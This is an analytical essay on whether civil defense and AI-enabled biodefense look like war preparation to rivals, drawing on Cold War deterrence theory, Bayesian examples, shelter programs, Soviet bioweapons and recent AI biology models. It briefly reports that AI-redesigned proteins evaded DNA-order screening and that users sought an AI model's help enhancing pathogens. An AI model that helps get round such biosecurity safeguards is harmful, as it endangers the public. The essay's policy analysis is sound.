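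Jervis thought the best arrangement was one in which a state loses little if another cheats it once, but loses a lot if cooperation breaks down for good. Shelters that let a government wait out a false alarm would help produce this arrangement, but the same shelters might also make a long war bearable, which would undermine it.

In *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, Bressler, Trager and Dafoe (2024) argue that states' welfare first falls and then rises as offense grows stronger. They still consider a large defensive advantage the best case, because attack is then difficult and states need few arms to deter it.

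### Schelling and the exchange of hostages

The economist Thomas Schelling had provided much of the reasoning for the idea that protecting people can be destabilizing. In a 1960 essay, reprinted as Schelling (2005), *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization*, he compared two retaliatory forces to an exchange of hostages. Ancient rulers who hated each other could keep the peace by each holding members of the other's family. Nuclear weapons that could kill civilians but not destroy the enemy's missiles could keep the peace in a similar way, because they gave neither side a reason to strike first.

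If civilians are hostages, protecting them weakens the arrangement. But Schelling mentioned civil defense only in a footnote. He suspected that American officials disliked it partly because they feared a "civil-defense race" with the Soviet Union. He thought Soviet officials might have the same fear, and wondered how much civil defense they were building in secret, and why. He said he was not trying to justify the American aversion.

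Schelling also wrote about how to use the risk of nuclear war to coerce an opponent. *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* (Gavin, 2026) argues that this advice conflicts with Schelling's work on stability. In a paper that President Kennedy read during the Berlin crisis of July 1961, Schelling recommended that any nuclear weapons used should serve to raise the level of risk and send a message, with the destruction of the target "incidental." In such a contest, shelters could be an advantage, because the side with better-protected people could let the danger rise further before giving in. This was essentially what Nitze and Kahn feared the Soviets would do. When a government plans to coerce a rival in this way, each therefore has good reason to worry about the other's shelters.

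The Heritage Foundation argued in 1984 that the danger came from unequal civil defense, and that war would be less likely if American and Soviet levels were similar. Equal protection would make it harder for one side to coerce the other. But each side would still be tempted to strike first, because destroying the other's warheads would reduce the deaths from retaliation.

In his essay, Schelling warned that a measure meant to stabilize could do the opposite if the other side misunderstood it. For instance, a government that wanted to keep its bombers safe from attack should choose flight patterns that visibly protected them over patterns that would help them attack quickly. He also proposed stationing Soviet observers around the United States who could investigate a false alarm within hours and report home. Observers could also watch civil defense evacuation exercises and report on them.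 Marshal Chuikov's proposal to disguise a real evacuation as an exercise would have made every later exercise more suspicious.

### Signals that only a peaceful state would send

The political scientists Charles Glaser and Andrew Kydd studied how a peaceful state might prove its intentions. They argue that it must do something that would be a much greater sacrifice for an aggressor. As Yoder and Haynes (2020) explain in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, Glaser's examples include spending less on the military, passing up easy opportunities to expand, and buying mainly defensive forces. An aggressor that did these things would give up chances of conquest that a peaceful state did not want anyway.

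Kydd turned the idea into a game with two rounds, the first less important than the second. Each side decides whether to cooperate without knowing if the other is peaceful or aggressive. In Yoder and Haynes's version, a peaceful state gets 2 points if both cooperate, 1 if it exploits the other, 0 if neither cooperates, and −1 if the other exploits it. An aggressive state's scores are the same, except that it gets 2 points for exploiting the other and 1 for mutual cooperation.

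Suppose each side thinks there is only a 10 percent chance that the other is peaceful, and the first round counts 22 percent as much as the second. Peaceful states cooperate in the first round and aggressive ones do not, so any state that cooperates in the first earns a peaceful partner's trust in the second. The expected scores are as follows.

| | Cooperates in the first round | Does not cooperate |
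|---|---|---|
| Peaceful state | 0.1 × (0.44 + 2) − 0.9 × 0.22 = 0.046 | 0.1 × 0.22 = 0.022 |
| Aggressive state | 0.1 × (0.22 + 2) − 0.9 × 0.22 = 0.024 | 0.1 × 0.44 = 0.044 |

The peaceful state does better by cooperating and the aggressive state by refusing, so cooperation is convincing evidence of peaceful intentions. With these scores and this level of trust, this holds only if the first round counts for 20 to 25 percent as much as the second. Below that range, an aggressive state would also cooperate to look peaceful, and above it a peaceful state would be too afraid to cooperate. Kydd showed that some suitable range exists however little the two sides trust each other.

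Yoder and Haynes tested the model on people in a laboratory. As Kydd predicted, peaceful players recognized one another best when the first round was neither trivial nor too important. But they cooperated much less often than the model predicted, and low initial trust made cooperation harder, although in theory it should not have. Real governments might do better, since they have experts and more time, but they also have more to lose.

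Shelters are a poor signal by this standard because they cost an aggressor about as much as they cost a peaceful state, and both get some use out of them. Montgomery (2006) identifies a related problem in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma*. When defense has the advantage, every kind of state buys defenses, so buying them reveals little about a state's motives, and a peaceful state has to make large concessions to show that it is peaceful.

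A government could make such a concession by leaving its people unprotected, much as the two superpowers did when they limited missile defense in 1972. But a frightened government might badly want that protection in case of war. It might do better to keep the shelters and give up weapons that are mainly useful for a first strike or an invasion. Jervis's article suggests a limit to this as well, because a peaceful state that has promised to defend distant allies may need some offensive forces to do so.

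### How much a shelter or an evacuation should change a rival's mind

Bayes' rule is a formula for how far a new piece of evidence should change a belief. It compares how often we would see the evidence if the belief were true with how often we would see it if the belief were false. In symbols, for a belief W (the rival plans war) and evidence E,

P(W given E) = P(E given W) × P(W) ÷ P(E)

where P(E) is the overall chance of seeing the evidence, whichever kind of government the rival has.

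An example with invented numbers makes the rule easier to follow. Suppose there are 1,000 rival governments, of which 100 are planning war and 900 are only cautious. Before we see any evidence, the chance that a given government is planning war is 10 percent. Suppose also that 90 percent of the governments planning war and 60 percent of the cautious ones would maintain a standing shelter program. Finally, suppose that 50 percent of those planning war and 2 percent of the cautious ones would order their cities evacuated.

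| What the rival does | Aggressive governments that do this | Cautious governments that do this | Chance that the rival plans war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maintains a standing shelter program | 90 | 540 | 90 ÷ 630 = 14% |
| Orders an evacuation of its cities | 50 | 18 | 50 ÷ 68 = 74% |
| Does not order an evacuation | 50 | 882 | 50 ÷ 932 = 5% |

The shelter program barely changes the estimated probability that a government is an aggressor. Nearly every aggressor has one, but so do most cautious governments, and there are many more of those. An evacuation is much stronger evidence because a cautious government would rarely order one.

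The Office of Technology Assessment drew much the same distinction in a chapter available on Atomic Archive. It expected the United States to notice if Moscow stocked shelters, trained people or brought in the harvest before a war, but wrote that such steps would be "more ambiguous than an evacuation." It also said that a government planning to attack might not evacuate its cities, because doing so could provoke an American strike, leave people on the roads when that strike came, or disrupt the economy for weeks. The example therefore assumes that only half of the governments planning an attack would evacuate.

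The 2 percent figure is the least certain. Cautious governments hardly ever evacuate cities in ordinary times, but Soviet and American planners both prepared to do so in a severe crisis, when a rival would be watching most closely. If 20 percent of cautious governments would evacuate, the chance that an evacuating rival plans war falls from 74 to 22 percent.

The starting estimate also matters. Someone who puts the chance of a planned war at 40 percent before hearing about the shelters should raise it to 50 percent afterward, while someone who starts at 10 percent should raise it to 14. They have reasoned equally well from the same evidence and still disagree, much as Pipes and Garthoff did about Soviet manuals.

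### When to plan for the worst

A worst-case reading skips this calculation and treats the rival as certain to be hostile, so a shelter program and an evacuation lead to the same conclusion. Yoder and Haynes describe a school of thought, offensive realism, that considers this prudent. Its supporters argue that governments can almost never be sure of each other's intentions, and that trusting an aggressor could be fatal.

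Caution makes sense when a mistake would be catastrophic and the precaution takes few resources. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a precaution uses 1 unit of resources and would prevent a loss of 100 units if the rival attacked. It is worth taking whenever the chance of attack is above 1 percent. A government that put the chance at 10 percent should already have taken it, and learning about the rival's shelters would not change whether it was worth taking.

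Now suppose a country is considering a first strike, and would lose 100 units in a war the rival starts but 60 in a war it starts itself. If the rival has a 14 percent chance of attacking, the expected loss from waiting is 14, far less than the certain loss of 60 from striking first. Attacking looks better if that chance is 74 percent, but much worse if it is 22 percent. In this example, the choice between peace and war could depend on whether 2 or 20 percent of frightened governments would evacuate their cities. A government that assumed the worst would set the expected loss from waiting at 100 and might attack because of shelters alone.

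Schelling's *The strategy of conflict* (1980) describes a similar problem with warning systems. A radar operator can mistake an attacking plane for a seagull, or a seagull for an attacking plane. More money and skill can reduce both errors, but with a fixed budget, making one less likely usually makes the other more likely. The KGB's RYaN instructions covered shelters and blood prices, which suggests that the KGB was more concerned about missing signs of an attack than about raising a false alarm.

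The danger is greatest when both sides think they will win if they strike first and lose if they wait. Schelling called this the worst kind of military confrontation in his book *Arms and Influence* (excerpted on the blog Isegoria). An evacuation takes days, which gives both governments time to talk but also time to become more frightened.

### Crisis measures in 1961 and 2022

According to Gavin, Kennedy read Schelling's Berlin paper while preparing a speech to ready Americans for possible military action. In the speech, on July 25, 1961, he asked Congress for $207 million for civil defense, mostly to identify and stock fallout shelters. He also asked for a larger army, the power to call up reserves and more than $3 billion for the armed forces. Nikita Khrushchev told Kennedy's disarmament adviser, John McCloy, who was visiting him, that the speech amounted to a preliminary declaration of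 war.

Kennedy wanted to discourage a Soviet move against West Berlin, so if Khrushchev meant what he said, he had misread a defensive measure. But shelters were a small part of what Kennedy announced, and a Soviet leader would have had reason to be alarmed by the troops alone. Khrushchev also had something to gain from sounding alarmed. The episode shows how a government can make its shelters look like part of a war plan by announcing them alongside troops.

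American officials made a more successful inference in January 2022. They told Reuters that Russia had moved blood supplies for the wounded close to the Ukrainian border, which they considered an important sign that its forces were ready to fight. A Ukrainian deputy defense minister denied the report, but Russia invaded on February 24.

The blood was useful evidence mainly because Russia already had more than 100,000 troops near the border, with the tanks and artillery needed for an invasion. Blood also spoils within weeks, so an army that is only trying to look threatening has little reason to send much of it forward. Grain, concrete and shelters last for years, and a government can acquire them without expecting to use them soon.

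### Swiss, Swedish and Finnish shelters

Large shelter programs do not reliably alarm other countries. Switzerland was not among the most feared countries in Europe, even though Swiss law required shelter space in new buildings from the 1960s. The country eventually had room for its entire population, a far larger share than American intelligence found in Soviet cities.

Foreign governments do not seem to have treated the Swiss program as preparation for an attack. American supporters of civil defense admired it and wanted to copy it. The Swiss had a large militia army, but it was organized to defend the country, and they had no means of invading a major power.

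There was some reason to suspect Swiss intentions. In 1958 the Swiss government declared that the army should be able to acquire nuclear weapons, and in 1962 voters rejected a ban on them. Officials kept studying the possibility until 1988. If Switzerland had built nuclear weapons, its shelters would have been offensive in Jervis's sense, because he describes city defenses that way, although its neighbors would probably have worried more about the weapons than the shelters.

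Sweden built about 64,000 shelters, with room for some 7 million people, and considered acquiring nuclear weapons but dropped the idea in the late 1960s. Finland has about 50,000 shelters, with room for 4.8 million of its 5.6 million people. Because Finland shares a long border with Russia, it is the best of the three cases for judging how Moscow reacts to a neighbor's civil defense.

Finland's 1947 peace treaty with the Soviet Union, Britain and their allies gives some idea of what worried Moscow. It limited the Finnish army to 34,400 people and the air force to 60 aircraft, and it banned submarines and bombers, but it did not limit shelters. Finland built most of its shelters over the following decades. Soviet leaders put heavy pressure on Finnish foreign policy during that time, but the shelters do not appear to have become a serious dispute.

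Finland joined NATO in April 2023, and Sweden followed in March 2024. Russia threatened military countermeasures and re-created its Leningrad Military District, which President Vladimir Putin linked to Finland's membership. Both countries had had shelters for decades, so the timing is fairly good evidence that Moscow cared much more about the alliance and the forces that might come with it than about the shelters.

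We can't tell from these cases what would happen if a nuclear superpower built shelters for everyone. All three countries were small, had no nuclear weapons, and were outside the main alliances during the Cold War. Any of these facts could explain why their shelters worried so few people. In the Bayesian example, a country that almost nobody expects to start a war attracts little suspicion even with a very large program. If observers initially put the chance that it will start a war at 0.1 percent, the shelters raise their estimate only to about 0.15 percent.

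### China's grain, fuel and foreign reserves

China is a harder case because it has a territorial claim that it may try to enforce. In April 2024 Mike Studeman, a retired admiral who had commanded the U.S. Office of Naval Intelligence, argued in the magazine *War on the Rocks* that President Xi Jinping was preparing the country for a confrontation over Taiwan. He cited both the military buildup and efforts to make China's economy and society more resistant to war and sanctions.

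China's stockpiles are large. The U.S. Department of Agriculture projected that by mid-2022 China, with less than a fifth of the world's people, would hold about half of the world's wheat stocks and more than two-thirds of its maize. China does not publish the size of its emergency oil reserve. It has reduced its holdings of U.S. government bonds from about $1.3 trillion in 2013 to less than $800 billion at the end of 2024, and has built a payment system that relies less on Western banks.

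Some of China's stockpiling and financial moves have more ordinary explanations. For years China bought maize from its farmers at high prices, which left it with more than 200 million tons in storage by 2016. The ruling party also has reason to store grain because it remembers a famine that killed tens of millions of people around 1960. It has reason to store oil because China imports most of its supply, much of it by sea. After Western governments froze about $300 billion of Russia's foreign reserves in 2022, any government on bad terms with Washington had reason to move some of its own reserves.

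The protection against sanctions deserves more attention than the grain. The United States and its allies hope to deter an attack on Taiwan partly by threatening China's economy. If China becomes less vulnerable to that threat, its economy stops being a hostage, much as a population would with good civil defense in Jervis's account. This would weaken deterrence even if Beijing wanted only to protect itself from a trade war.

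China's military forces are better evidence of what it might do than these reserves are. The Pentagon estimated that China had more than 600 nuclear warheads in mid-2024 and expected it to have more than 1,000 by 2030. China has the world's largest navy by number of ships and many missiles that can reach Taiwan. In early 2025, photographs showed new Chinese barges with long folding bridges for unloading vehicles onto a beach without a port. Jervis observed that governments worry most about transport facilities that have no commercial value, and these barges seem to have very little. They are strong evidence that China wants to be able to invade Taiwan, but they do not show that it has decided to.

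John Culver, a former CIA analyst, concentrated on sudden changes. In an October 2022 article for the Carnegie Endowment, he argued that a planned invasion would give months of warning. He expected China to increase missile production sharply, stop releasing soldiers whose service was ending, and take visible steps to protect its economy from sanctions. An advantage of this approach is that it can reduce suspicion as well as increase it. Observers who look for a surge and do not find one have some reason to think that war is not close. A stockpile that has been growing for a decade gives them much less information about timing.

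### Preparedness campaigns in Europe

In January 2024, Sweden's minister for civil defense, Carl-Oskar Bohlin, warned that war could come to Sweden. That November, the government began sending more than 5 million households a booklet on what to do in a crisis or war. Norway also sent a booklet to every household, and Finland published its advice online. In March 2025, the European Commission proposed that people in the European Union be able to manage on their own for 72 hours in an emergency. The plan covered floods, epidemics and cyberattacks as well as armed conflict.

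Earlier the same month, the Commission's president had presented a plan to raise up to €800 billion for defense. Russian officials responded mainly to the military spending. Dmitry Peskov, Putin's spokesman, said that the European Union was discussing its own militarization, with Russia as the main adversary, and that Moscow might have to respond. In October 2025 Putin promised a response to what he called Europe's militarization, and mentioned Germany's ambition to have the strongest army in Europe.

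These statements are only indirect evidence of how Russian planners see European preparedness. The Kremlin uses talk of a hostile Europe to justify its own military spending and the war in Ukraine, so its spokesmen would probably have complained anyway. Still, they could have cited the booklets, shelters and emergency kits, but chose to talk about armies and money instead.

They may also have had little to gain from mocking civil defense. In November 2024, around the time the Swedish booklets went out, a research institute of Russia's emergencies ministry said it had started producing mobile shelters that could protect 54 people for 48 hours. The institute said they were for natural disasters and industrial accidents as well as explosions and radiation. Some Western news reports linked the shelters to the American decision, made public a few days earlier, to let Ukraine fire longer-range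 missiles into Russia. The timing may have been a coincidence, and a shelter for 54 people is very weak evidence of Russian plans.

The European campaigns run continuously, and a three-day supply of water and canned food would do little to help a government planning an attack. Russian analysts would have more reason to worry if Finland began evacuating its border towns during a crisis while NATO troops were arriving. Finnish officials might do that if they thought Russia was about to invade.

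## AI-enabled biodefense and suspicion of biological weapons

Biodefense includes the vaccines, drugs, disease monitoring and protective equipment that limit the harm from a biological attack. Like a fallout shelter, a vaccine protects people without attacking anyone. But scientists sometimes have to handle dangerous microbes to develop one, and a weapons program could use the same skills and equipment. A rival therefore has more reason to suspect a biodefense laboratory than a shelter.

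The evidence on how AI affects these suspicions is recent and indirect. Biodefense without AI has a longer history, in which governments have suspected weapons programs that did not exist and have also hidden a real one.

### Moscow's doubts about Nixon's renunciation

On November 25, 1969, President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would end its offensive biological weapons program. Over the next three years, the United States destroyed its stocks in front of American and foreign reporters. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister, Boris Petrovsky, toured former weapons facilities that were about to become cancer laboratories, and complained that the visit was superficial. The Soviet Union had signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons, that April, but by then its leaders had probably approved a huge secret program of their own.

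Suspicion of the United States played some part in that decision, according to Zilinskas (2016) in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*. He and Milton Leitenberg interviewed former Soviet weapons scientists, who recalled compulsory KGB briefings on biological weapons the Americans were supposedly still developing. The usual story was that the United States had closed its military laboratories and moved the work to universities and private companies, which a tour of the closed laboratories could not have disproved.

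Mirror-imaging probably contributed. In 1970 a journal of the U.S. Army's staff college published an article about hypothetical weapons that would harm only certain ethnic groups. Zilinskas thinks Soviet officers may have read it as a sign of American policy, because such an article in a Soviet military journal would almost always have had official approval.

American intelligence made matters worse. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a summary of Leitenberg and Zilinskas's book, describes a deception campaign in the late 1960s that falsely implied a secret American program. The two historians call the campaign "a horrendous mistake." According to the Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012), they concluded that Soviet officials appear to have increased production of an anthrax weapon because they wrongly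 believed the Americans were doing the same.

Fear explains only part of the program. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Politburo, wanted money to modernize Soviet biology, which had fallen far behind after Stalin and Khrushchev suppressed genetics. He reportedly said the party would not pay for ten new drugs but would give "full support" to one weapon. Zilinskas believes the heads of Soviet intelligence must have known the American program had ended. Some people in Moscow may have sincerely misread Nixon's decision, and others may have found the misreading useful, much as Hines thought some American analysts had found the Soviet threat useful.

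The Soviet documents on the decision are still secret. Zilinskas also points out that the words "biology" and "biological" do not appear in the two volumes by Hines and colleagues. The officers who talked freely about nuclear war either did not know about the enormous biological weapons program or kept quiet about it, so their silence about other subjects, including shelters, is weak evidence.

American suspicions of a Soviet biological weapons program were correct. An anthrax outbreak killed more than 60 people in Sverdlovsk in 1979, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The State Department's *Foreign Relations, 1977–1980, Volume XXVI* traces the outbreak to a biological weapons factory that violated the Biological Weapons Convention. In 1989 a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain and described the program. Documents in the National Security Archive's *Cracking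 open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (2010) show Soviet leaders debating how to keep covering it up. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992, but Russia denied it again under Vladimir Putin.

Someone who assumed the worst about Soviet biology in the 1970s would have been much closer to the truth than someone who assumed the worst about Soviet civil defense. American analysts could photograph bunkers and estimate how many people they held. They had much less evidence about a weapons program that operated behind an ordinary-looking civilian drug industry.

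### Why the treaty depends on purpose

Article I of the convention bans microbes and toxins of types and in quantities that have no protective or other peaceful justification. It does not rely on a list of forbidden microbes, because a vaccine developer may need the same organism as a weapons developer and any fixed list would soon be out of date. The same vial can therefore be legal in one laboratory and illegal in another, depending on why each laboratory holds it.

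Article I also bans weapons, equipment and delivery systems designed to use such agents for hostile purposes or in armed conflict. Tucker reports in *Biological Threat Assessment* (2004) that several legal scholars believe this second ban makes no exception for defensive research. With such an exception, a government could collect every component of a weapon and claim it was for research.

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention agreed in 1986 and 1991 to exchange annual declarations on subjects such as their biodefense programs and high-security laboratories. Other governments can compare these with scientific publications, satellite photographs and the accounts of defectors, and a facility missing from the declarations is a useful warning. But the declarations give nobody the right to inspect a laboratory. They can't prove that a country has no undeclared laboratories, or show what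 the staff of a declared one intend to do with their work.

Negotiators spent six years on a protocol that would have added compulsory declarations and inspections, but the United States rejected it in the summer of 2001. Dando and Whitby (2025) quote the American ambassador, Donald Mahley, as saying that the approach used for other weapons was "not a workable structure" for biological ones. He was right that inspectors could not see a scientist's purpose. But they might still have found a large factory or a store of munitions, which vaccine research would not easily have explained.

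The Soviet Union, which had an illegal program to hide, had also resisted on-site inspections when the two governments discussed chemical and biological weapons in the late 1970s. The Americans said their own resistance was meant to protect their defenses and their companies' secrets. A refusal to accept inspectors was therefore ambiguous evidence, as a Soviet refusal to limit civil defense would have been.

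### The projects disclosed in 2001

Weeks after Washington rejected the protocol, Miller, Engelberg and Broad (2001) revealed in *U.S. Germ Warfare Research Pushes Treaty Limits* that American agencies had been secretly copying parts of a biological weapons program to understand the threat. Officials call such work threat assessment.

| Project | Agency | The work | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
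| Clear Vision | CIA | Built and tested a model of a Soviet-designed germ bomb, without a fuse and other essential parts | To learn how well a weapon that might be for sale would perform |
| Bacchus | Defense Threat Reduction Agency | Assembled a small production plant in Nevada from commercial equipment and ran it with harmless substitutes | To learn how easily others could build one and how to detect it |
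| Jefferson | Defense Intelligence Agency | Planned to reproduce a modified anthrax strain that Russian scientists had described | To test the vaccine that American soldiers were receiving |

Lawyers at the CIA and the White House approved the bomb tests because the tests were meant for defense. A State Department official argued afterward that the treaty banned building even part of a germ bomb, whatever the reason. Another official agreed, saying "a bomb is a bomb is a bomb." James Leonard, who had led the American delegation that negotiated the treaty, called the secret research "foolish, but not illegal."

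I think the bomb model is the hardest of the three to defend, because the treaty's ban on weapons does not mention protective uses. The CIA's best argument was that a device without a fuse was not a weapon. The anthrax plan was easier to justify under the purpose test, as long as the quantities stayed small and the scientists really were testing a vaccine.

The US government had left the projects out of its annual declarations. No one briefed President Clinton on them, and the Pentagon did not tell the White House about the Nevada plant. Tucker thought that if Iran had secretly done the same work, the United States would almost certainly have accused it of violating the treaty.

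In a briefing transcribed in International Information Programs' *U.S Meeting Biological treaty Obligations, Defense Says* (2001), the Pentagon's spokeswoman, Victoria Clarke, said that hostile countries should learn as little as possible about American defenses. She denied that the wish to keep the projects secret had led Washington to reject inspections, but administration officials had told Miller and colleagues that secrecy was a significant reason.

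Foreign governments said little. In *International Reaction to Secret U.S. Bio-Weapons Research Muted*, Brugger quotes a European official who feared that the projects would make it "much easier for others" to pass off questionable work as biodefense. The September 11 attacks came a week after the disclosures and drew attention elsewhere. The episode is good evidence that defensive research can look like weapons work, but it doesn't show that rivals respond to such research by preparing for war.

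Planned American spending on civilian biodefense rose from $414 million in 2001 to about $7.6 billion for fiscal 2005, after someone mailed anthrax spores to politicians and journalists. Tucker warned that the increase could create a "biological security dilemma" in which rivals would start similar research out of fear and some of it would gradually become offensive. The Soviet increase in anthrax production makes his warning plausible, although Moscow already had a weapons program when it misjudged the American one.

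### Russia's complaint about laboratories in Ukraine

Leonard told Brugger that debatable violations rarely become important unless some government takes them up for unrelated reasons. Russia had such a reason after it invaded Ukraine in February 2022, and it repeatedly accused Ukraine and the United States of running biological weapons programs in Ukrainian laboratories. The United States had paid to improve those laboratories under a program that grew out of efforts to secure dangerous materials left over from the Soviet Union. Ukraine and the United States denied the accusation. United Nations disarmament officials said they knew of no biological weapons programs in Ukraine, according to The New Arab's *Russia fails in UN Security Council bid for Ukraine, US bioweapons inquiry*.

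Moscow had expressed suspicion before the war. On February 4, 2022, Putin and Xi Jinping issued a joint statement that questioned whether the biological activities of the United States and its allies complied with the convention. Zilinskas had observed in 2016 that the old story about weapons research hidden in universities and companies was still in use under Putin.

Russia used both of the treaty's complaint procedures. Under Article V, it called a meeting of the members in September 2022, which ended without agreement on whether the allegations had merit, according to Arms Control Law's *Russia’s apoplexy over biological research* (2022). It then complained to the UN Security Council under Article VI on October 24. A draft resolution would have set up a commission to investigate and report by November 30, according to Security Council Report's *Ukraine* (2022).

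The council voted on November 2. Only Russia and China supported the resolution, while the United States, Britain and France opposed it and the other ten members abstained. It needed nine votes to pass, and even with nine, any of the three opponents could have vetoed it. The procedure can therefore hardly settle an accusation, true or false, against a permanent member.

We can't tell from the complaint whether Russian leaders believed it, because accusing Ukraine of hiding biological weapons also helped them justify their war. But the episode shows that an openly acknowledged health program can draw this kind of accusation, especially when an enemy runs it near the accuser's border.

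### What AI adds

AI might help at several stages of the response to an outbreak. Software can search hospital reports and genetic sequences for unusual patterns, propose vaccines and drugs for laboratories to test, and forecast which supplies a government should stockpile. Advocates present such measures partly as deterrence. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), a Harvard report, combines preventing, detecting, attributing and recovering from biological threats in one strategy. Elizabeth Sherwood-Randall had been Biden's homeland security adviser. A suspicious foreign reader could quote the report's title, like Carter's Directive 41, as proof that civilian protection was part of a military strategy.

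Private companies provide some of the tools. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* (May 2026) announced a program that gives vetted developers and U.S. government partners access to GPT-Rosalind, an AI model for biological research. According to an update to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-Rosalind-5.5* (2026), eligible organizations worldwide have been able to use the model since September, subject to vetting. A KGB officer who told scientists in the 1970s that American companies were secretly doing the government's biological work would have found this arrangement suspicious.

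Governments also have peaceful reasons to want such tools. *Newly created viruses are a warning* (Guerra, 2026) argues for several layers of defense because scientists have shown that AI can help produce new viruses. *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* (Kaelber, 2026) recounts that the AI company Anthropic recently disclosed five cases in which users hid their countries while asking its model, Claude, for help making pathogens or toxins more dangerous. A government worried about such people would want better biodefense even if it had no hostile plans.

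Measurements so far address only parts of the problem. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) covers evaluations of the model in medicinal chemistry and genomics, and separate evaluations of biological and chemical risks. These test what a model can do. A high score would not show how many lives a country could save in an epidemic, just as Boeing's tests of buried machines could not show that the Soviet economy would recover.

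In October 2025, Microsoft researchers and their colleagues reported in *Science* that AI-redesigned versions of dangerous proteins could get past the software that DNA suppliers use to screen orders. After developers updated the software, it caught about 97 percent of the designs judged most likely to work. The result is useful for preventing attacks, but it isn't evidence of how well a country would cope with one.

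Much of the writing on AI and vaccines is about what AI could do in the future. Gavi's November 2026 interview *Could AI help us develop vaccines against viruses that don’t yet exist?* and CIDRAP's *Artificial intelligence could usher in a new era of vaccine development* are two examples. Design was already the fastest stage for at least one COVID-19 vaccine. Moderna settled on its design within two days of the virus's genetic sequence becoming public in January 2020, but American regulators did not authorize the vaccine until December. AI will make a large difference to a country's safety only if it also speeds up testing, manufacturing and delivery, or provides vaccines before an outbreak starts.

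Some Russian coverage has already emphasized the danger. On June 4, 2026, six days after OpenAI announced its biodefense program, a Russian computer-security news site published *Рецепт новой пандемии. Система GPT-Rosalind научилась собирать вирусы в обход защиты организма* (Antipov, 2026). In the headline, the site called GPT-Rosalind a "recipe for a new pandemic" and said it had learned to assemble viruses that evade the body's defenses. The site also reported that OpenAI had held back a public release because of the risk of biological weapons. Restricting access was a safety measure, but it also gave the site a reason to call the model dangerous. This is a trade publication's headline, so it is not evidence of what the Russian government thinks.

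### The case for assuming the worst

An analyst could argue that a rival's AI-enabled biodefense is preparation for war because protection makes a biological weapon safer for the rival to use, biodefense research resembles weapons research, and secrecy keeps outsiders from telling the two apart.

Contagious weapons can spread back to the country that uses them. Former Soviet scientists told Zilinskas and Leitenberg that China was a likely target. Zilinskas reasons that contagious weapons would have been a poor choice against China because the disease could have spread to neighboring countries. A government that had secretly vaccinated its own people would have less to fear from using such a weapon.

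But vaccines don't protect people from nuclear retaliation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a biological weapon would spread back to the attacker's country and kill 1 percent of its population, and that a vaccine would reduce this to 0.1 percent. Suppose also that nuclear retaliation would kill 20 percent. If the victim has a 50 percent chance of identifying the attacker, and always retaliates when it does, the vaccine reduces the attacker's expected loss only from 11 percent of its population to 10.1 percent. If the chance of identification is 1 percent, the expected loss falls from 1.2 percent to 0.3 percent.

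The vaccine therefore matters much more to an attacker who expects to remain unknown. Better methods of tracing an attack would make a rival's vaccines less worrying, which is a good reason to develop those methods alongside vaccines. This is less reassuring for a country with no nuclear weapons and no nuclear-armed ally.

An attacker needs protection only against its own weapon. A public program against many diseases is an expensive way to get that protection, and it makes more sense for a government that doesn't know which diseases it will face. The United States stockpiles enough smallpox vaccine for its entire population, although the disease no longer occurs naturally, because it fears that someone else might release the virus. A sudden, secret effort to vaccinate troops against one rare disease would be a stronger sign that a government planned an attack, but it might also do that because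 it expected to be attacked.

The United States vaccinated its soldiers against anthrax openly and slowly. By January 2003, after six years and more than $250 million, only 83,000 of 2.4 million service members had completed the full series, according to *Pathogens as Weapons* (Koblentz, 2004). The United States invaded Iraq two months later, partly because it believed that Iraq had biological weapons. Anyone who had taken the vaccinations as a sign that the United States itself meant to use such weapons would have been wrong.

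Biodefense also makes an enemy's biological weapons less useful. Koblentz argues that these weapons depend heavily on surprise, since a country that knows what to expect can organize its medical response. A government with a secret biological weapon might therefore object to a rival's vaccines because they threatened its plans, though it could hardly give that reason openly.

The premise that biodefense research resembles weapons work is stronger. Koblentz found that attackers have a large advantage in biological warfare because defenses cost more and take longer to develop. He estimated that a new biodefense vaccine took eight to ten years and $300 million to $400 million to develop, and thought it unclear whether biotechnology would eventually favor the defender. If attackers keep the advantage and outsiders can't tell defensive research from offensive research, this is the most dangerous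 of Jervis's four situations.

AI could make defensive and offensive biological research harder to tell apart. To design a vaccine against a virus that doesn't exist yet, scientists have to predict what such a virus might look like, and their predictions could help someone who wanted to make it. Computer work also leaves less for satellites and inspectors to find than a factory does.

Still, governments can choose research that looks less threatening. Disease monitoring, better ventilation and hospital planning do not require creating a new pathogen. Even threat assessment can sometimes be done through computer simulation. *United States biodefense, international law, and the problem of intent* describes how Los Alamos scientists simulated smallpox outbreaks in model cities, which helped clarify the debate over whether to vaccinate everyone or only selected groups. Governments would find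 it much harder to explain military-scale production or devices for spreading disease as defensive.

**Secrecy.** The Soviet program shows that a government can hide weapons work behind civilian research, so outsiders can't dismiss this premise. But defenders also have reasons for secrecy, because they don't want to publish their weaknesses or give terrorists instructions. As a compromise, Tucker suggested that the United States declare all its biodefense projects, including the classified ones, and withhold only sensitive technical details. That would not have proved the 2001 projects harmless, but other governments would have learned of them from Washington rather than from a newspaper.

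In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would develop an AI system to help verify the Biological Weapons Convention. Such a system could compare declarations with scientific papers, purchases and satellite photographs, and flag discrepancies much faster than human analysts. It would still have to infer purpose from incomplete evidence. Russia and China would also have little reason to trust its conclusions if only Americans could examine the system and its data.

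Sharing the results of biodefense would be more convincing than declarations alone. If a country gives its rival an effective vaccine, it loses most of the advantage it could gain by using that disease as a weapon. Sharing a vaccine is therefore a better signal of peaceful intentions than building shelters. A company can ship doses abroad or license the design to foreign manufacturers, while missile defenses and bunkers are much harder to share.

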